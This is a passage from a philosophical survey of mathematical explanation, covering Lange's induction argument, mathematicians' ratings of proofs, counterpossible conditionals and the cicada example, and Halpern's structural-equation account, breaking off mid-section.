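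There are infinitely many fractions → Their copy in the field is infinite → The field is infinite

A shorter proof avoids fractions. The elements 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on must all be different, since if two were equal, subtracting one from the other would give a sum of 1s equal to 0. So there are infinitely many elements. A defender of determination can accept both chains, because one fact may have several grounds. But then a graph needs both chains, and we still have to say what would happen to the conclusion if only one of them failed.

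The word "determines" also needs its own justification. A theorem from logic concerns which axioms stay true when we discard some of the objects they describe. "If x is below y and y is below z, then x is below z" is about all x, y and z, so it stays true however many numbers we discard. "Between any two numbers there is another" is true of the fractions but becomes false if we keep only the whole numbers. According to the theorem, a set of axioms stays true under every such removal if and only if we can restate it using only "for all" claims like the first. This equivalence supports both directions equally well. A defender of the theory can argue that the form of the axioms determines whether they stay true, because they stay true when they have such a form and not when they lack it. But by the same reasoning, whether they stay true determines whether the form is available. According to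 the theory, the direction is in the mathematics, but here we choose the first direction because of our sense of what explains what, which the theory was supposed to account for.

### Understanding first

Internalists can accept that result. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, hold that whether a piece of mathematics explains depends entirely on whether it produces the right kind of understanding. In an earlier theory of this kind, Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos identified understanding with a well-organised schema, a structure in long-term memory that helps a person fit new information to old. On their theory, a proof is likely to explain if it draws attention to the parts that matter, helps the reader organise them and does not overload working memory. They think Steiner's favourite proofs tend to explain because a characterising property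 gives the reader something to attach the new theorem to.

The direction then comes from the reasoner. A proof can explain a theorem to a specialist and leave a student baffled, and two proofs that run in opposite directions could explain things to two different people. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal about scientific theories. They treat intelligibility as a value that scientists attach to qualities that make a theory easier to use, so it varies with their skills and background knowledge. They add that we can still test it objectively, for example by checking whether scientists can foresee a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Explanation in mathematics could likewise be relative to a reader without being a matter of taste, but it would not give us an order among the theorems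 themselves.

### Does induction explain?

Induction is a standard method of proving that something holds for every whole number, and philosophers disagree about whether such proofs explain why their theorems are true. Kitcher thought they did, and James Robert Brown considers them more explanatory than the diagrams that prove the same theorems. Gila Hanna, Hafner and Mancosu think they are generally not explanatory. Lange (2009) tried to replace these intuitions with an argument in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*.

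Let P(n) be the claim that the first n whole numbers, starting from 1, add up to n(n + 1)/2. The ordinary proof first checks P(1), which holds because 1 × 2/2 = 1. It then shows that if the formula is right for some number k, it is also right for k + 1:

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

So P(1) leads to P(2), P(2) leads to P(3), and so on for ever. Lange points out that we could start at 5 instead. The first five numbers add up to 15, which is 5 × 6/2. The step above takes us upwards from there. To go down, we remove k from the sum of the first k numbers:

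k(k + 1)/2 − k = (k − 1)k/2

This is the formula for k − 1, so P(5) implies P(4), and so on down to P(1). The new proof is longer, but it covers every number.

Lange argues that if the ordinary proof is explanatory, so is the one that starts at 5, because the starting point is the only difference between them. But then P(1) would be part of the reason why every case holds, including P(5), and P(5) would be part of the reason why P(1) holds. Explanations cannot be circular, and it would be arbitrary to choose one proof over the other, so neither explains. Since almost any theorem that has one kind of proof also has the other, Lange concludes that inductive proofs are generally not explanatory.

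Lange's argument about induction assumes, without establishing, that explanation has an asymmetric order. Lange thinks that without such an order, supposed explanations would only show illuminating connections between mathematical facts. He also recognises that a sceptic could extend his worry from induction to every proof by arguing that any proof arbitrarily favours some axioms over others. The parallel postulate and the Pythagorean theorem show how natural that extension is.

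Lange leaves his opponents one reply, which is that P(1) is not an arbitrary starting point if the number 1 is ontologically prior to the others, though he finds that priority dubious. Whether inductive proofs explain would then depend on the unsettled dispute about numbers. The construction that deRosset and Linnebo favour introduces 1 before 5, while a structuralist holds that no number is prior to another. Even if 1 is prior to 5, it takes a further step to show that the truth of P(1) is prior to the truth of P(5).

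Baker (2010), in *Mathematical Induction And Explanation*, rejects the claim that if one of the two proofs is explanatory, so is the other. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, report his reply that ordinary induction has a "minimality" that the proof from 5 lacks, and that Lange has not shown this to be irrelevant to explanation. The proof from 5 does need an extra, downward step. This exposes a gap in Lange's argument, but it does not explain how economy could make P(1) responsible for P(5). A shorter proof can save the reader effort without following any dependence among the facts.

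Hoeltje and colleagues dispute a different step in Lange's argument. The premises of an explanatory proof explain its conclusion, here the general claim that P(n) holds for every n. Lange's argument also requires them to explain P(5), which follows only if the general claim explains its instances. Lange supports this step with an example from physics, in which Coulomb's law explains why a charged wire has a certain electric field in general, and thereby why it has that field at a distance of 5 centimetres.

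Hoeltje and colleagues think that general claims do not explain their instances. If they did, Lange would not need the proof from 5. The general claim would explain P(1), so P(1) could not help to explain the general claim, and induction would fail as an explanation. Hoeltje and colleagues argue that a general claim about finitely many things is like a long conjunction, and a conjunction holds because its conjuncts do. The instances should therefore explain the generalisation, which is the grounding rule for "every". They see no reason for this order to disappear or reverse when there are infinitely many instances.

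In a later paper, Lange denied that his argument relied on this premise. Hoeltje and colleagues therefore look for a weaker premise that would still support the argument. If a generalisation explains all its instances except those that explain it, the circle does not arise, because P(1) and P(5) are among the exceptions in the two proofs. If only laws explain their instances, the argument covers only theorems that count as mathematical laws, and Lange himself has written about theorems that he regards as coincidences. For Coulomb's law, Hoeltje and colleagues suggest that the field at 5 centimetres may have its value because it is a law that fields behave in this way, rather than because all fields do.

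Their own view is that some inductive proofs are recipes for constructing an explanation of each instance, and that the instances together explain the general claim. This seems right about the general claim, but it doesn't settle the order of the instances. The upward recipe derives P(5) from P(4), while Lange's downward recipe derives P(4) from P(5). One reason to prefer the upward recipe is that we define the sum of the first five numbers as the sum of the first four, plus 5. This brings back the question of whether definitions reveal an order in the mathematics or create one.

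Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, avoids the circle by denying that there are two explanations. He argues that the two proofs have no important asymmetry and offers a criterion that counts them as the same proof. Lange's argument requires them to be different, because it needs two competing explanations. If Dougherty is right, we lose both the arrow from P(1) to P(5) and the arrow from P(5) to P(1), because the single proof contains both routes. That may preserve induction as a form of explanation, but it doesn't settle which case depends on the other. McCarthy, in *Induction, constructivity, and grounding*, gives induction an explanatory role using principles that resemble a constructive theory of meaning, in which the meaning of a claim is tied to how one could prove it.

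### What mathematicians judge

Philosophers often support these theories with examples that they themselves find explanatory, but researchers have begun to ask larger groups. In 2015, Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Mathematicians who called a proof explanatory also tended to call it useful and precise, and tended not to call it intricate. In a follow-up, 112 mathematicians rated the same proof on 20 adjectives and did not agree closely. "Explanatory" was not one of the 20, so their disagreement is only indirect evidence about explanation.

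Mejía Ramos and colleagues showed mathematicians two proofs side by side and asked which better explained why the theorem holds, a task people find easier than giving ratings. The theorem was a simple one: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. All nine proofs came from a book by Philip Ording that proves this statement in 99 ways. Sixteen mathematicians in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers made 20 comparisons each, 760 in total. The researchers asked them to ignore how a particular audience might receive a proof. A statistical model then turned their choices into a score for each proof.

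| Proof | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factorises, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Puts y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that no other x satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Same argument as the elementary proof, in much more detail | −0.18 |
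| Taylor series | Expands the polynomial as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Deforms a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

The mathematicians agreed closely. Mejía Ramos and colleagues repeatedly split them into two random groups, scored the proofs separately for each group and correlated the scores. The average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the scores from Auckland and Rutgers was 0.909.

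Some of the scores conflict with what philosophers have said about kinds of proof. Proclus and many later writers thought that proofs by contradiction do not explain, and visual proofs are often cited as proofs that do. The proof by contradiction scored much higher than the visual one. There was only one proof of each kind, so the result counts against sweeping claims but does not establish new ones.

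The elementary and two-column proofs present the same mathematical argument, but their scores imply that a mathematician would choose the elementary one about 85% of the time. If explanatory value depended only on which facts a proof cites and in what order, the two should have scored about the same. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail made the two-column proof harder for expert readers to understand, despite the instructions. The agreement among mathematicians is therefore poor evidence for an order in the mathematics. They have similar training and all know school algebra well, so they may simply find the same things easy to follow. The study also did not test the direction of dependence, since all nine proofs had the same conclusion and no participant had to say which of two facts holds because of the other.

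Johnson, Johnston and colleagues asked people about direction. Their participants preferred "9 ÷ 3 = 3 because 3 × 3 = 9" to "3 × 3 = 9 because 9 ÷ 3 = 3". Johnson and colleagues conclude that people follow the conceptual order of the operations, in which multiplication comes before division. The preference fits Poggiolesi's theory well, since we can define division as undoing multiplication. But it also fits the hypothesis that people explain what they learned later by what they learned earlier.

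A separate dispute is about how often mathematicians talk about explanation. Steiner thought they routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate, while Resnik and Kushner thought they rarely describe themselves as explaining anything. Counting the word "explain" does not settle this, because authors also explain their notation and their plans for the next chapter. In *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, D'Alessandro (2025) instead took a random sample of 5,000 mathematics papers from the preprint repository arXiv, gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 200 batches of 25, and asked it to report passages about why a result holds. The first pass returned many weak examples, and a stricter second pass left about 1,250 passages from 735 papers.

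D'Alessandro estimates that a fifth of these passages are clear cases, three fifths are borderline and the rest are poor. On that basis, about 3% of the papers contain a clear claim about explanation, and about 12% contain something at least borderline. In one passage, the authors admit that they still do not know why the Leech lattice, a regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, plays the role it does in their work, and hope that a future classification of certain surfaces will help explain it. Logic and combinatorics had more passages than their share of the papers would predict, and probability and statistics had fewer, although the samples for logic and for probability were small. These figures suggest that explanation is a real but occasional concern in research papers, but they don't measure how often mathematicians discuss it at the blackboard.

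He also asked Gemini which philosophical theory best fits the passages. Its answer listed many cases of unification and many in which authors point to an underlying structure, but did not single out one theory. When he pressed it on the hard cases, its answers leaned towards pluralism or a theory based on understanding. This is weak support for any of the theories. The original instructions included a long extract from an encyclopedia article that describes them, and told the model to look for proofs that unify cases or reveal underlying structure, so it is not surprising that the collection contained such proofs.

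### Reasons that come from the search

If the direction of an explanation lies in the reasoner, it should be possible to change the direction by changing how someone reaches the answer. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025), in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, looked for this effect in logic puzzles. In one of their examples, four statements A, B, C and D are each true or false, and there are six clues:

1. The four are not all true.
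2. If A and B are true, so is D.
3. If C is true, so is A.
4. If C and D are true, so is B.
5. If D is true, so is C.
6. C or D is true.

The only solution is that A and C are true and B and D are false. By clues 5 and 6, C is true whether or not D is, so A is also true. If B were true, D would be too, and all four would be true, so B is false. Then D is false by clue 4. Someone who solves the puzzle this way might say that the answer comes out as it does because C is true.

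We could also begin by guessing that D is true. Then C, A and B are true by clues 5, 3 and 4, which contradicts clue 1. So we make D false, and the rest follows. A person who took this route might give the falsity of D as the reason. Kardeş and DeDeo call this a fictitious contingency. The solver could have avoided the mistake of supposing that D was true, and the mistake makes D's falsity, which was necessary, seem to have depended on something.

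They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a simulated subject. Each puzzle had four variables, between four and six clues and exactly one solution, and no clue was redundant. Some puzzles had a clue that fixed one variable outright, such as "A is true". Others had a pair of clues like 5 and 6 above, and some had neither kind of shortcut. The model received 20 versions of each puzzle, each with the clues and variables in a different order. It had to solve the puzzle, check the answer and name a single variable as the main reason for the solution. The results cover 31,988 runs.

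There are four variables, so a random choice would name any given one 25% of the time. When a clue fixed a variable outright, the model named that variable 52% of the time, and 68% when no competing reason was available. When a pair of clues fixed the variable, the figures were about 35% and 50%. When the model had guessed wrong about a variable and gone back, it named that variable 36% of the time. The model was also much more likely to give a variable as its reason if that variable appeared in more clues than any other.

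Kardeş and DeDeo say that these runs demonstrate that their theory is testable, but are not evidence about how people behave. They plan experiments with students. The model was instructed to keep track of any assumptions that turned out to be false, which may have encouraged one of the effects. Even so, the experiment shows how a "because" can acquire a direction that nothing in the logic supports. They write that the backtracked variable is prominent only because of the path the search happened to take, not because of any "inherent logical priority".

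An agent who drew her arrows this way could not rely on them. If she began the puzzle above with C and her predictor began with D, they would agree about all four statements but put different ones upstream. Neither could draw any arrows until the search was over, and by then both would already have the answer.

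## Testing dependence by supposing a mathematical truth false

An explanation that depends on how someone searched for an answer can change when the search does. In counterfactual theories, explanation depends instead on what else would have been different if a given fact had not held. Many philosophers treat causes this way. For example, Suzy's throwing a rock explains why a bottle broke because the bottle would not have broken if she had not thrown the rock.

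For mathematics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that uses two conditionals, which we can call forward and reverse. A fact F explains another fact G if the forward conditional is true and the reverse conditional is false:

Forward: if F had failed, G would have failed.

Reverse: if G had failed, F would have failed.

A true forward conditional shows that F makes a difference to G, and a false reverse conditional gives the explanation its direction. Let F be "7 × 13 = 91" and G be "91 is not prime". The forward conditional is "if 7 × 13 were not 91, 91 would be prime", which sounds right because 91 is not the product of any other two whole numbers greater than 1. The reverse conditional is "if 91 were prime, 7 × 13 would not be 91". It sounds just as true, but the test supports an arrow from F to G only if it is false.

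Facts with several grounds cause a separate problem. The number 12 is composite because 3 × 4 = 12, but it would still be composite if 3 × 4 were not 12, because 2 × 6 = 12. The forward conditional, that 12 would not be composite if 3 × 4 were not 12, is therefore false. Similarly, if a dropped match burns a patch that lightning would have burned anyway, it is false that the patch would not have burned without the match.

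### Impossible worlds

On the standard semantics, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. If A is true in no possible world, the conditional is called a counterpossible, and it counts as trivially true because there are no worlds to check. In the same way, "every unicorn in this stable is asleep" is true of a stable without unicorns.

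The forward and reverse conditionals are therefore both true for any two mathematical truths. The test requires the reverse conditional to be false, so it implies that no mathematical fact explains another. Without that requirement, it would imply that every mathematical fact explains every other truth.

Many philosophers think that some counterpossibles are false. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give the example of Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. If he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but sick children in Afghanistan would not have been cured. To allow some counterpossibles to be true and others false, Daniel Nolan added impossible worlds to the semantics. He also proposed that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one. Conditionals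 with possible antecedents then keep their old truth values, because the closest worlds where the antecedent is true are still possible ones.

Huang and Wen divide impossible worlds into two kinds. Some, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50, break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic. We can still reason about such a world, and they think gold would still be a metal there. In the other kind, which they call anti-logical, the model assigns each sentence a truth value directly, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

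Arithmetic fits this division awkwardly. Classical logic alone does not rule out "13 is not prime", because it has no axioms about numbers, but classical logic together with the usual axioms of arithmetic does. If we keep all of these axioms, only an anti-logical world can make the sentence true, and in such a world we cannot reliably infer one truth from another. If we give up some axioms, we can go on reasoning, but we have to choose which ones. Impossible worlds therefore allow the reverse conditional to be false, but whether it is false depends on which worlds count as closest, which the semantics does not settle.

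### The case for trivial truth

Timothy Williamson defends the standard view, vacuism, partly because it gives a stronger logic. Suppose C would be true if A were, and C logically implies D. On the standard semantics, D would also be true if A were. If the semantics includes impossible worlds, this inference can fail, because C but not D might be true in the closest world where A is true. Mathematicians make such inferences in every proof by contradiction, such as the proofs that √2 is irrational.

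Williamson also offers an explanation of why some counterpossibles seem false. People tend to reject "if A were true, C would be true" once they accept "if A were true, C would be false". This habit is reliable when A is possible, but it misleads us when A is impossible, because both conditionals are then trivially true. On this view, our judgement about Hobbes and the children is an understandable mistake.

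Huang and Wen reply that vacuism leaves no way to distinguish a substantive hypothesis from an absurd one. They also think it has trouble with proofs by contradiction, although a vacuist can say that mathematicians assert only the conditionals they can derive and do not need the others to be false. On the loss of logical strength, they cite French's result that every theorem of the vacuist's logic is also a theorem of the logic with impossible worlds, if we read each conditional with the added proviso that its antecedent is possible. Logical strength is therefore lost only for impossible suppositions, but these are the only suppositions the test uses for mathematical facts.

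Vacuism may well be the right account of the English word "would". If so, defenders of the test could introduce a technical conditional, but they would have to state its rules instead of relying on what sounds right.

### Cicadas and the number 13

*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2017) sets out the most detailed rules. It starts with the role of mathematics in explaining physical facts. Its example, from Alan Baker, is a group of North American cicadas with life cycles of 13 or 17 years. Ecological conditions limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas' predators also have regular cycles. Predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years can be present every time a 14-year cicada emerges, while only those with cycles of 1 or 13 years can be present every time a 13-year cicada does. Prime cycles help cicadas avoid predators,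 so evolution favoured these cycles.

If the fact that 13 is prime helps explain why cicadas have 13-year cycles, then it should be true that if 13 were not prime, cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. Baron and colleagues evaluate such conditionals in the same three steps as ordinary ones. They choose what to hold fixed, change the fact in question, and trace the effects on everything else.

One objection to supposing a mathematical truth false is that changing one fact about numbers would ruin all the others. If 5 + 7 were 13, then, since 5 + 7 is 12, 12 would be 13. Subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1, and it would soon follow that all numbers are equal. Baron and colleagues reply that this argument holds too much fixed. They compare it to an argument about John, who wore a green jacket to a photo shoot. If he had worn a blue one, the argument goes, the green jacket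 would have been blue, so green would be blue. This argument mistakenly keeps the fact that he wore the green jacket while supposing that he wore another. Similarly, anyone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 should normally stop assuming that it is 12.

In the cicada example, they suppose that 13 has the factors 2 and 6 as well as 1 and 13. If this leads to a contradiction, they hold less of number theory fixed and try again, until they find the largest part they can keep. If there are several largest parts, we choose between them according to our interests. The result is a new operation, multiplication*, which matches multiplication except that 2 and 6 give 13 instead of 12. They call this change a "surgical strike" on 13.

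To reach the insects, they also hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and the lengths of life cycles in years. A period of 13 years then divides into six periods of two years or two periods of six. Predators with those cycles would overlap with the cicadas, so a 13-year cycle would no longer be the best choice. The same method gives different answers for other changes:

| Supposed change | Would cicadas keep 13-year cycles? | Reason |
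|---|---|---|
| 13 also has the factors 2 and 6 | No | Predators with 2-year and 6-year cycles would overlap with them |
| 12 also has the factors 5 and 7 | Yes | A 12-year cycle gets worse, but a 13-year cycle is as good as before |
| 13 also has the factors 19 and 23 | Yes | Ecological limits rule out predators with such long cycles |

Numbers also correspond to many other physical quantities, and Baron and colleagues let all those correspondences break. Otherwise a change in arithmetic might turn the inverse square law into an inverse cube law, which could prevent galaxies from forming, and without galaxies there would be no cicadas. They do not try to justify keeping only the correspondence with life cycles. They assume from the start that the conditional about 13 is true and describe what we must hold fixed to get that result. An agent who does not already know which conditionals are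 true could not use the procedure in this way.

### Extending the test to pure mathematics

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, apply the approach to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. One of their examples is that the product of any three consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 6. The usual explanation is that at least one of the three is even and exactly one is divisible by 3.

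To test the part about even numbers, they suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 is even. A product of whole numbers is even only if at least one of them is, so under this supposition 503 × 504 × 505 is not even. Every multiple of 6 is even, so the product is not divisible by 6, and the forward conditional is true. They hold fixed as much as possible of the mathematics upstream of the changed fact and let the downstream mathematics vary.

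According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska want a single theory of explanation for both science and mathematics. On their theory, an explanation shows how the thing explained would have been different if the facts that explain it had been different. Causal explanations do this. So does the mathematical explanation of why nobody could walk around Königsberg crossing each bridge exactly once, because it shows that such a walk would have been possible if some bridges had been missing. Applying the theory to pure mathematics requires counterpossibles.

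The attraction of such a theory is that "because" would mean the same thing for bottles, bridges and prime numbers. One objection, given in the encyclopedia, is that the theory may count too much as explanation. If we could not arrange our stamps in a 9 × 9 square, we would not have 81 stamps, but the fact that 9 × 9 = 81 doesn't explain why we have 81. The theory also inherits any weakness in the rules for counterpossibles.

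### What else changes when 13 does

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that these suppositions face three problems that ordinary counterfactuals do not. The first is that contradictions keep coming back. Multiplication* is supposed to leave 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 4 = 12 as they are. But we can now work out 2 × 2 × 3 in two ways:

2 × (2 × 3) = 2 × 6 = 13

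(2 × 2) × 3 = 4 × 3 = 12

Either 12 equals 13, or we must give up something, such as one of these equations, the number 12, or the rule that we can substitute equals for equals. Multiplication* also conflicts with the theorem that each number greater than 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, since both 12 and 13 would equal 2 × 2 × 3.

Multiplication* itself is still consistent, because a table that assigns one output to each pair of numbers contains no contradiction, even if one entry is unusual. But the associative law, under which the grouping of the factors does not matter, fails. Baron and colleagues can therefore have a consistent operation, but they cannot also keep nearly all the theorems about multiplication, as they claim to. If we keep the associative law instead, other products change too. For example, 4 × 6 is 2 × (2 × 6), which becomes 2 × 13, or 26.

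Baron and colleagues anticipate that further contradictions may appear and reply that we need to remove only the ones that matter to the conditional. When we imagine Suzy not throwing the rock, we don't revise history back to the big bang to make her behaviour fit. This reply is reasonable for the cicadas, because the associative law doesn't affect how their predators behave. It is weaker in pure mathematics, where the consequent of the conditional may be a theorem that depends on the law we have given up.

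The example about 504 raises the same difficulty. Kasirzadeh argues that, since 504 = 252 × 2, supposing 504 is not even leads to the absurd result that 2 is not divisible by 2. She thinks logics that tolerate some contradictions do not automatically help, because someone still has to show that these contradictions are tolerable.

Her second objection concerns the effects of the change. For 503, 504 and 505, she thinks there is almost nothing to trace, because supposing that none of the numbers is even already includes what we need to know about their product. For the cicadas, the effects depend on how we make 13 fail to be prime. We could suppose that its only factor is 1, so that it isn't divisible by itself. It would then have fewer factors than a prime, so a 13-year cycle would be at least as good as before, and the cicadas would keep it. This also seems a smaller change than adding two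 factors. Whether the conditional "if 13 were not prime, cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" is true therefore depends on a choice that the procedure doesn't settle.

Kasirzadeh suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication* because it gives the expected answer. Their own account supports this, since they set out to recover truth values they had already assumed.

Her third objection is that we learn nothing from these suppositions. We can use causal counterfactuals to predict and control events, and we can explore different ways a window might have stayed whole, but nobody knows what the world would be like if 2 + 2 were not 4. She thinks the cicada explanation works because, given the ecological limits and the pressure from predators, the best cycle has to be a prime number of years, which we can see without imagining a different arithmetic. The claim that we learn nothing seems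 too strong for pure mathematics, because mathematicians often learn a great deal by exploring an assumption that later turns out to be impossible.

Another question is whether the changed number is still 13. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* argues that the procedure changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues reply to a similar worry about 17 that it would keep many of its properties even if it were composite, such as coming between 16 and 18 and being the number of the Star in a tarot deck. They also think we can simply stipulate that we are talking about 17. A structuralist who holds that a number has no nature beyond its relations to other numbers has reason to reject both replies.

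### A test that is too easy to pass

Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, grants that counterpossibles can be non-trivially true or false. He argues that a counterfactual theory would still make explanation too easy and fail to capture its asymmetry. The number 123,321 illustrates the problem. It is one of the sixteen calculator numbers divisible by 37, and comes from the row 1, 2, 3. Each of the following would count as explaining why it is divisible by 37:

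123,284 is divisible by 37, and adding 37 gives 123,321.

123,358 is divisible by 37, and subtracting 37 gives 123,321.

123 + 321 = 444, which is divisible by 37.

In each case the forward conditional seems true. If 123,284 were not divisible by 37, then 123,321, which is 37 more, would not be either. The sum 444 matters because 123,321 = 123 × 999 + 444, and 999 = 27 × 37. Yet few people would accept that 123,321 is divisible by 37 because 123,284 is.

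Lange adds that more information about what depends on what can even make an explanation worse. The example of the neighbouring number, 123,284, makes this plausible. Whatever remainder 123,284 might leave when divided by 37, we know that 123,321 would leave the same one. This covers every case, but it doesn't help explain why 123,321 actually leaves a remainder of 0.

We could exclude all three explanations by rejecting any explanation whose reverse conditional is true. If 123,321 were not divisible by 37, then 123,284 would not be either, and the same goes for 123,358 and 444. But this test would also exclude explanations that people want to keep. Mark Steiner explained why √2 is irrational by the fact that a prime occurs an odd number of times in the factorisation of 2. If √2 were rational, no prime would occur an odd number of times, so this reverse conditional is true too. Whenever each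 of two facts would be false if the other were, we need some reason to treat the reverse conditional differently from the forward one.

### Problems that no program can solve

Computability theory has precise rules for counterpossibles. In *Counterpossibles in Science* (2018), Matthias Jenny argues that computability theorists rely on them when they compare problems that no program can solve. Two such problems are the halting problem, of deciding which programs eventually stop, and the validity problem, of deciding which sentences of first-order logic are true whatever their non-logical words mean. Jenny accepts that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, but he rejects as false the claim that we could then also decide every question of arithmetic.

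Relative computability gives these claims an exact meaning. We imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers every question of one kind, and ask what a program could do with its help. To solve the halting problem with an oracle for validity, we write a sentence stating that if a machine follows a given program's rules, it eventually stops. We then ask the oracle whether this sentence is valid, which it is exactly when the program halts. But even with this oracle, no program could decide every question of arithmetic. For example, none could always determine whether a given program halts on every input.

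A vacuist can reply that these are ordinary truths about programs with oracles, and that the "would" is only a convenient way of stating them. Even if that is right, relative computability, unlike multiplication*, separates the conditionals without relying on anyone's intuitions.

Comparing problems by oracles gives an order that is only partly asymmetric. An oracle for arithmetic would solve the halting problem, but an oracle for halting would not decide all of arithmetic. But an oracle for either halting or validity would solve the other. Given an oracle for halting, for example, we can test whether a sentence is valid by writing a program that searches for a proof of it and stops when it finds one. In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed pairs of undecidable problems in which neither can be solved with an oracle for the other.

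Where the order is asymmetric, the two-conditional test reverses it. If arithmetic were decidable, the halting problem would be too, so the forward conditional is true. If the halting problem were decidable, arithmetic might still not be, so the reverse conditional is false. By the test, the halting problem is undecidable because arithmetic is. But textbooks often explain the undecidability of arithmetic by that of the halting problem, since anyone who could decide arithmetic could decide which programs halt. The conditionals can therefore be exact and asymmetric and still give the wrong direction for "because".

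Relative computability also does not order the facts in a logical graph. A single fact, such as what a particular program outputs on a particular input, poses no undecidable problem, because some program prints the right answer, so all such facts are on the lowest level of computability.

### Can we reject the reverse conditional?

Reverse conditionals can also sound true in causal cases. Someone might say that if the bottle had not broken, Suzy would not have thrown the rock. Lewis usually excludes such conditionals by holding the past fixed until just before the event we are changing. Suzy threw the rock before the bottle broke, so her throw stays fixed when we suppose the bottle whole. Mathematical facts have no order in time. Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, notes that even some counterfactual theorists accept that dependence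 can run both ways where explanation runs only one way. They need something more to explain the one-way direction, and he questions whether what works for causal explanations will work for non-causal explanations.

In *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, Gijsbers (2017) proposes that the ingredient is a choice of definitions. His example uses countable sets, whose members we can pair off with some or all of the natural numbers. The set of all pairs of natural numbers is countable, and a mathematician would explain this by pointing out that the natural numbers are countable. Gijsbers first applies the test by comparing different sets, which avoids supposing anything impossible. The real numbers are not countable, and neither is the set of all pairs of real numbers. But the comparison works equally well from the pairs back to the numbers, so the test does not show which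 fact depends on the other.

Gijsbers therefore keeps definitions fixed and asks what changes when we vary one of the objects they connect. By the usual definition, the natural numbers are trivially countable, but we need a proof that the pairs of natural numbers are. We could instead define a countable set as one whose members we can match one-to-one with some or all of the pairs. This definition picks out the same sets, but now the pairs are trivially countable and the numbers need the proof, so the arrow reverses. Gijsbers accepts that the asymmetry belongs to mathematical practice and not to the sets.

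He also asks what happens to the area of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 if one side becomes 2. If the angles stay the same, the other sides also become 2, and the area rises from √3/4 to √3. If the other two sides stay the same, the triangle collapses to a line and has no area. If the area stays the same, the angles or the other sides must change. The geometry is the same in all three cases, and the answer depends on what we choose to hold fixed.

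The other proposals also assume a direction of dependence from the start. Baron and colleagues hold upstream mathematics fixed and let downstream mathematics vary, so they need to know which is which before they evaluate the conditional. Structural equations make the reverse conditional false only because the modeller has already decided which fact gets an equation.

We can reject the reverse conditional for 91 if we hold 7 × 13 = 91 fixed and suppose that 91 is prime anyway, which breaks the link between being prime and having no such factors. But we could equally break that link by holding the compositeness of 91 fixed and supposing that 7 × 13 is not 91. The forward conditional would then be false, and the arrow would run from the compositeness of 91 to the product. Someone who prefers the first supposition can say that 91 is composite because of its factors, but this assumes the dependence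 the test was supposed to establish. The same choice arises in functional decision theory when an agent supposes that her function returns something it does not and asks whether a predictor's program would also return something different.

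## Structural equations for mathematical facts

Supposing that a function returned a different value requires a rule for what else would change. The equations for the forest fire gave such a rule for matches and lightning, and Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, applies the same method to arithmetic. He sees no real conceptual difference between explaining a child's poor school results by a year of remote lessons and explaining one fact about a number by another. People often follow "because" with a proof, which suggests to him that they think of proofs as causal explanations, even though the facts being proved are not causal.

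Halpern's main example is the question of why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is the calculation 62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373. Another uses Fermat's two-squares theorem, which states that an odd prime is the sum of two squares if and only if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Since 4373 is prime and equals 4 × 1093 + 1, it is the sum of two squares. Halpern wants a definition of explanation that ranks the theorem above the calculation.

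An explanation should tell people something they did not know. A man's years in an asbestos factory may explain his lung cancer to a stranger, but not to a colleague who already knew about them. In the usual models of knowledge, people know whatever is true in every situation they consider possible. Mathematical facts are true in every possible situation, so everybody would already know all of them, and none of them could serve as an explanation. Halpern's solution is to let people treat impossible situations as possible. Someone who doesn't know that a 200-digit number is prime can then consider a situation in which it isn't, even though that situation contradicts number theory.

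### Three variables and a theorem

The model needs three variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

P: 4373 is an odd prime.

R: 4373 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

S: 4373 is the sum of two squares.

P and R are roots, and S has an equation:

P → S ← R

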